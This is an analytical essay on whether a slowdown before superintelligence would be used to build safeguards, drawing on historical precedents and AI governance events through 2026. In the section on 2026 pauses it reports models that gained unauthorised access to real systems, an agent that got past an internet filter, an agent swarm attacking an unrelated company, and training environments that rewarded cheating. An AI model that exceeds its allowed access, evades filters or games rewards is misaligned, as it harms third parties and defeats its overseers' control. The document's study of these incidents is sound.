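Superintelligence might also have saved many of the people who would die during a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may turn up, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay.

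His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, better medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

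(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. The best delay before launching superintelligence is now usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. The delay is short if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. But if the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, then in the model, it is best never to launch. In many cases Bostrom favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the brink of superintelligence and pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

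His result about slow research is awkward for gradualists. It concerns technical safety, but the same reasoning applies to institutions. If nobody builds safeguards during a delay, people die waiting and the survivors are no better protected. Gradualists therefore need to explain how the extra years would be used.

Bostrom's calculation counts years of life, not influence. One version weights each year by its quality, so one could treat disempowerment as a lower quality of life. But even if life after superintelligence were half as good as life today, the acceptable risk would fall only from about 97% to 94%. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake will probably want to wait longer than the formula recommends, as will many people who care about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified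 for their sake if the delays reduced the risk of extinction.

A two-year pause is too short to build a safeguard that takes twelve years, though it might be long enough to test and finish one begun ten years earlier. The danger might also be easier to see by the time of the pause, which could help persuade doubters. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For example, if only the most careful companies paused, the least careful would take the lead.

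### Reasons to expect wasted years

Some writers think people lose control partly because society fails to use the time it has. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) defines policy myopia as the tendency to prioritise visible crises over invisible structural risks. He expects it to get worse when AI systems choose what people see, because these systems will favour whatever attracts attention.

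Suppose a ministry has ten analysts, two of whom study how automation will affect tax revenue in fifteen years. A benefits scandal breaks, and the minister moves both to the emergency team. After the third such scandal, they resign. The ministry now knows less about the long-term problem, its officials seem slow and ill-informed compared with the AI system that advises them, and the minister lets the system decide more. According to Sahoo, institutions that repeat this can eventually neither challenge AI decisions nor update the values built into the systems decades earlier.

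Sahoo simulated this process with a set of linked equations. Without countermeasures, human capacity fell to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With formal ways to contest decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, it still reached that point, but in 25 to 35 years. These numbers follow from the equations he chose, so they are not a forecast. His more useful point is that the crises that distract a government from building a safeguard also drive away the people who could have built it, so the work starts late and takes longer.

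Sahoo's remedy includes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which could not be diverted to a crisis and which only a supermajority could change. Such budgets would have kept the two analysts in their posts, but they would be as hard to adopt as other kinds of entrenchment. Sahoo also seems too pessimistic about crises, which sometimes get prevention started.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is even more pessimistic. Its author accepts most of the optimists' assumptions, including that AI improves smoothly, the systems are reasonably kind, people learn a lot from early experiments and defences work. The author still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and thinks 80 years is unrealistically long.

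The argument is that AI systems can copy and modify themselves, so even after a good start, the lines more inclined to acquire resources will grow faster and make up more of later generations. An agreement to leave the Earth to people would have to survive every generation, and these may pass hundreds or thousands of times faster than human ones. The author thinks only a permanent safeguard would be enough, and that somebody has to build it before too many systems have stopped caring about anything people value.

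One commenter replied that nobody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have foreseen their consequences, and that trying to plan so far ahead would probably make the challenge harder. The author admits to being very uncertain, and the argument depends on competition continuing indefinitely with no single authority able to restrain it. Still, the argument gives people a reason not to relax after twenty calm years, because a safeguard that has worked so far may be about to fail.

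### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Governments can already reduce many dangers by acting early. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters reward governments for doing so. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in each county, then looked at how the president's party did in a county when spending there changed, allowing for national swings.

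Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no detectable votes.

But preparedness did far more good. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. A president with $27,000 could spend it on relief and gain one vote, or spend it on preparedness and prevent roughly $200,000 of damage before the next election but get no political credit. These are averages, so an additional project might do less good than those the government had already chosen.

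Presidents seem to have understood the incentive. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly aimed at terrorism. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) puts preparedness at 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010.

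Impatience doesn't fully explain why voters ignored disaster preparedness, because they ignored even projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term. They also ignored relief that went to communities, such as grants for clearing debris, and rewarded only payments to individuals. Perhaps people notice money they receive more readily than damage that was prevented.

Other research is more encouraging about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted, but were still more willing to pay for relief. The research WashU describes found that people opposed preparedness because they lacked information about its advantages, not because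 they had never experienced a disaster.

These findings are compatible, because people can support preparedness when a researcher asks about it and still forget it when they vote, especially if no candidate mentions it. So politicians may have more freedom to prepare than they think, but they can't count on voters to reward them for it at the next election.

If voters treat AI in the same way, governments will find some safeguards much easier to adopt than others. A dividend goes to individuals, so a politician can expect credit for it, as Alaska's governor did when he promised to restore the full dividend. Inspectors, caseload limits and a second source of options for committees are more like flood control, for which politicians can expect less credit. A government could easily send out dividend cheques while neglecting the measures that would stop a later government from cancelling the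 dividend.

### Thirty years of factory laws without inspectors

Britain's early factory laws are an example of lost time. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours' work a day. In 1819 it banned cotton mills from employing children under nine and applied the twelve-hour limit to everyone under sixteen. It left enforcement to local magistrates, who were often friends of the mill owners and sometimes owned mills themselves. In 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told Parliament that the 1819 law had led to only two prosecutions.

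The Factory Act of 1833 created four paid inspectors, who could enter mills, question workers and punish owners. It also limited children under thirteen to 48 hours of work a week, a rule that applied to the youngest first and to twelve-year-olds from 1836. As that deadline arrived, the government proposed to exempt the twelve-year-olds, but it dropped the bill after winning a Commons vote by only two.

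The four inspectors appointed under Britain's 1833 Factory Act could not watch some 3,000 mills closely. Owners and parents lied about children's ages, which was easy because England did not register births nationally until 1837. Economic historians disagree about how much the act reduced child labour and how much new machinery did. But the act created officials whose job was to find breaches and report them to the government, and Parliament used their reports when it strengthened the law in 1844.

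In the model's terms, Britain had passed a law by 1802 but didn't start building a working safeguard until about 1833. Counting statutes would therefore be a very misleading measure of how much of the time it had used. Neither the children nor most of their parents could vote, so people with little formal power can sometimes get protection. But they had allies in Parliament, and the economy still needed their labour.

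### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

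Diplomats had spent some of the thirteen years since the first warning negotiating a framework treaty, which they finished two months before the news of the ozone hole. They could move quickly afterwards because they had already started. Sahoo's account leaves out cases like this, in which an alarming discovery sped up prevention.

The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Members also had to meet regularly to review the science, and they used those meetings to tighten the limits. Rich countries had to stop producing almost all CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and from 1991 they had a fund to pay for the change. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

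Even the ban on CFCs needed continued monitoring and enforcement. In 2018 scientists using a network of measuring stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

The ozone problem was easier than AI in important ways. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, scientists could measure the damage, and no government had to worry that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war.

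### Y2K

Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Specialists had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s. If the time available to prepare ran from 1970 to 2000 and work started in 1996, 87% of that time had already passed.

The Year 2000 computer repairs succeeded because they took only about four years. The American government told its agencies to fix their most important systems by March 1999, nine months before the deadline. A presidential council coordinated the work, and a congressional subcommittee published a grade for each agency. Federal agencies spent more than $8 billion, and the country as a whole spent roughly $100 billion. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000.

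Critics concluded that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, since countries such as Italy had done far less and also had few problems. They may be partly right, but latecomers could install software that others had already repaired, and many of them depended less on computers. Anyone who prepares successfully for AI should expect the same criticism, because people who never see the harm can't easily tell whether the safeguard prevented it.

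### What made the difference

| Case | Deadline | Responsible body | Money | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory laws before 1833 | No later targets | Local magistrates, as one duty among many | None set aside | Hardly any prosecutions |
| Factory Act of 1833 | Hours limits phased in by 1836 | Four full-time inspectors | State salaries | Visits, prosecutions and fines |
| Montreal Protocol | Dated cuts in production and use | Regular meetings of members, with scientific panels | A fund for poorer countries | Trade restrictions |
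| Y2K in the United States | 1 January 2000, with earlier official targets | A presidential council and managers in each agency | More than $8 billion for federal agencies | Public grades and pressure from regulators |
| American disaster preparedness | None | Half a dozen departments and agencies | $195 million a year | No detectable penalty from voters |

These cases suggest that people use time well when they face a deadline and someone has the responsibility, money and power to make others comply. The evidence is limited because we can't tell from three successes how often the same arrangements fail. But the factory laws are a fairly good comparison, because the country and the industry stayed the same while enforcement changed.

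A deadline does little by itself. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. Most have never reached it, and those that miss it face no penalty.

AI has no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000, so people would have to create one. The trigger point that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could serve as a deadline, but they propose it mainly as a way to agree that something serious is happening. Governments might agree and still do nothing. AI companies would also know best how much of their research AI was doing, and they might have reasons to underreport it.

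A legislature could deal with both problems by attaching consequences to the trigger in advance. It could give an independent office the right to inspect the companies' records, and pass a law that starts caseload limits and payments into a public fund as soon as the office reports that AI does half the work. A later legislature could repeal the law, and companies would lobby it to do so. But the companies would have to win a vote to stop the safeguards, and if the legislature was too busy or divided to act, the safeguards would start on time.

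## How governments and AI companies have used their time since 2023

### What the 2023 letter wanted six months for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could continue during the pause and that people could keep using the systems already on the market.

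The letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track the most capable systems and large computing facilities, introduce watermarks and audits, settle who is liable for harm, and fund safety research. The last proposal was for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy. This proposal largely overlaps with the four safeguards.

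None of the leading labs paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023 and released its first chatbot that November. Governments did more. The UK opened an institute to test advanced models in November 2023, and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The EU extended its rules on defective products to software, effective December 2026, although the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. No government seems to have made a serious start on the last item.

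In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, this time without asking for a fixed number of months. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and scientific agreement that it could be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. He says nobody had a good use for the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

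This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to most of the letter's proposals for governments. Governments don't need a dangerous model to set up a regulator or a public wealth fund. If the US government had saved 1% of GDP a year from 2023, on the same assumptions as before, it would have had nearly $1 trillion after three years. That would pay each American only a little over $110 a year, but the fund would already have managers and rules, and later governments could add to it.

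### Ten entries, three of them relevant

The table lists the main measures that governments and AI companies have adopted or announced, in order of their start dates. It also includes one that the British government has promised but not yet introduced.

| Measure | Legal force | Start date | Which safeguard it advances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the largest models | State law | 1 January 2026 | None directly |
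| "Trump Accounts" for American children | Federal law | July 2026 | Shared wealth, on a small scale |
| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | Announcement by the two governments | Announced September 2026 | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | 29 September 2026 | None directly |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | Voluntary | October 2026 | None directly |
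| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Voluntary experiment | Announced November 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, similar to SB 53 | State law | 1 January 2027 | None directly |
| California's SB 947, on automated dismissals | State law | 1 July 2027 | Accountable decision-makers |
| Duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act | EU law | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027 | Accountable decision-makers |
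| A British law on the most powerful models | No bill as of September 2026 | None | None |

Only three entries in the table advance any of the four safeguards, and two of those have not started. None of the entries adds to people's bargaining leverage or gives citizens AI tools for oversight. American dockworkers did gain leverage in this period, but by striking. Most of the civic tools came from volunteers, researchers and a few public agencies such as Brazil's comptroller general.

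The EU's postponement is the most important change for human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for systems such as hiring software were due to begin. Those duties now start in December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, start later. The main argument for waiting was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and companies could reasonably object to having to meet unfinished standards.

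The Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the same two dates. The final law fixes the dates, which is better because companies that dislike the duties can no longer gain time from slow work on standards, though they can still lobby for another postponement.

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill to create them. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

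American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York settled the final text of its law in spring 2026, and developers had to register from November. But both laws are designed for disasters. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Gradual disempowerment could happen in full without triggering either law. If an insurer replaced all 2,000 of its claims staff with AI, for example, there would be no incident to report.

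The legislators behind these laws don't think the laws are enough even to prevent disasters. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI (California's, New York's and Illinois's SB 315) urged the labs to slow down together. They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

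The White House accord is weaker than any of the state laws because nobody can enforce it. The six technology companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This could help the public learn what the companies are doing, but it gives outsiders no power to change what the companies do.

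### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, just as the six-month pause called for in the open letter would have ended. The company promised to pause developing more capable models if it lacked adequate protections. This was probably the closest any leading lab came to what the signatories wanted, although it was a promise to pause later and only if necessary.

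In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom's worry that careful companies would lose the lead to careless ones is a serious argument for the change. But the company itself judges whether its lead is significant, and a promise to pause would matter most in a close race. OpenAI also removed its cap on investors' returns.

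The new version relies on published plans and regular reports instead. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, protections against misuse, alignment, and advocating ways for governments to manage AI risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August report was 186 pages long and disclosed that Anthropic had already developed a model more capable than its strongest released one.

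### What staff did during the pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026 without having promised to. The largest effort began before the public knew of any incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in early April the company decided its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer. If the engineers stayed ten weeks on average, they did nearly 29 person-years of work.

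In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the environments are where it attempts them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and faulty ones were appearing faster than staff could check them. The freeze lasted about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and restored those only after fixing them.

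On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused outside tests of unreleased models, its own tests for a shorter time, and the riskier training environments for several weeks. Staff built software to detect and block escape attempts and moved the most dangerous tests into better-isolated systems. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed.

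The extra effort in spring, when 150 engineers were working on security, missed that a model had got into somebody else's computers. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, pointed out that this incident, the earliest of the three, happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began the review that found it two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic accepts that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran.

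OpenAI's pauses followed a more serious incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with their task. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. AP reported that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional protections. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model planned for October.

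Both companies therefore used their pauses almost entirely for security and alignment. None of the work that Anthropic describes concerns shared wealth, bargaining leverage or civic oversight, and OpenAI's condition for resuming was also technical. This is unsurprising, since the pauses were mostly responses to security failures, and the engineers who fix those aren't especially qualified to design a dividend. Both companies also employ economic policy staff and published ideas about taxes and public funds in the same year, but those were suggestions for governments and could have been written without a pause.

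Alignment work indirectly helps some of the four safeguards. A law-following drone protects citizens only if it actually refuses illegal orders. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but published it anyway because it "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A drone that reasoned this way about an order to fire on protesters would not protect them. AI delegates also need to be reliable before anyone lets them negotiate a lease.

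The pauses did much less to slow the replacement of workers. In August 2026, a firm could still replace its bookkeepers with models already on sale. Firms could also keep adopting existing models during a much longer pause in training, and people's influence would continue to shrink as they did so. A ten-year pause might therefore lengthen the window by considerably less than ten years.

### What "pacing the frontier" is supposed to buy

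On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

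The letter's text appears in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories think society may need to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". This list is much shorter than the 2023 one and omits institutions for handling economic and political disruption. The letter doesn't specify whether "oversight" includes oversight by citizens.

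The signatories also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. OpenAI's involvement makes the letter less independent of the companies than staff petitions usually are, but it also suggests that the companies' leaders would accept a limit that applied to everyone.

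Amodei goes further in his September essay. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because he thinks a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other suggested uses for the time: more careful operations, better ways to understand what happens inside models, and longer testing.

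Amodei also writes in the essay that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. But none of his three steps would organise that deliberation. The first puts outside evaluators inside AI companies, the second has companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and the third seeks agreements with authoritarian governments. He knows that politics is slow, and in the essay with Anthropic's unemployment proposals he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

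At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Amodei would also give the government power to block a dangerous model. Liability and the power to block would make somebody answerable for decisions about the models themselves, but they would not help a benefits claimant or a warehouse worker.

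### How much time it would buy

These proposals would gain little time compared with how long safeguards take to build. Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model from the AI Futures Project. All of its figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty.

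| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Using his model, Lifland calculated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

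California's SB 947 will take effect nine months after the governor signed it. On Lifland's estimates, even the legal waiting period would gain five months, which is less time than California is giving employers to prepare for one fairly modest law. Five extra months would make little difference to a public wealth fund.

Lifland himself wants much more. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that because the American lead is far shorter than that, it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, a company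 acting alone can't gain enough time even for its own plan.

A longer slowdown would need verification. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement to Cold War limits on missiles. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Politics is at least as large an obstacle. Within days of Amodei's first essay, President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a hoax.

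Embedded evaluators partly address the verification problem, because even with incomplete access they can check much more than outsiders can from satellite photographs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. Thezvi doubts that the companies have given evaluators everything they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

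### Learning or postponing

One could read this record as evidence that institutions are learning. California is the best example. Governor Newsom vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 the next year, and the rules on automated dismissals also became law on a second attempt. During its spring freeze, Anthropic fixed problems before they caused a known accident, and after the July incidents it required outside testers to follow stricter practices. In a September follow-up, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and it added new tests. AI companies now let in evaluators who can criticise them in public, which would have been hard to imagine in March 2023.

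The other reading is that governments and AI companies are postponing safeguards. The EU put off its oversight duties a few days before most of them were due. Britain has promised a law since 2024 but has no bill. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules without an equally strong replacement. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The White House accord has no penalties, so a company that breaks it loses only some of its reputation.

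Both readings seem right about different things. Companies and some states are learning how to prevent disasters, usually just after an incident frightens them. They learn fastest when a failure is sudden and embarrassing and the people responsible can fix it themselves. Gradual disempowerment has none of these features. Of the four safeguards, human oversight is almost the only one with a deadline that could be postponed. In that respect, the EU's delayed duties are still further along than a public wealth fund or a right to an official reply.

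The EU will provide a fairly good test of the two readings. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and national authorities have trained staff to enforce the duties, the sixteen extra months will have gone into preparation. Another postponement in autumn 2027 would be strong evidence for the pessimistic reading.

Less than four years of very fast progress is weak evidence about a transition that might last decades. Legislators who had to react to a new model every few weeks might do better with ten quiet years, or they might lose interest without any incidents to alarm them. The share of the window that has already passed is also unclear. If the window opened with the 2023 letter and lasts thirty years, about an eighth of it had passed by the end of 2026, and there is still plenty of time to start. If it closes at the beginning of 2030, more than half had passed by then. Someone judging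 Britain's factory laws in 1806 could not have known that inspectors would come in 1833.
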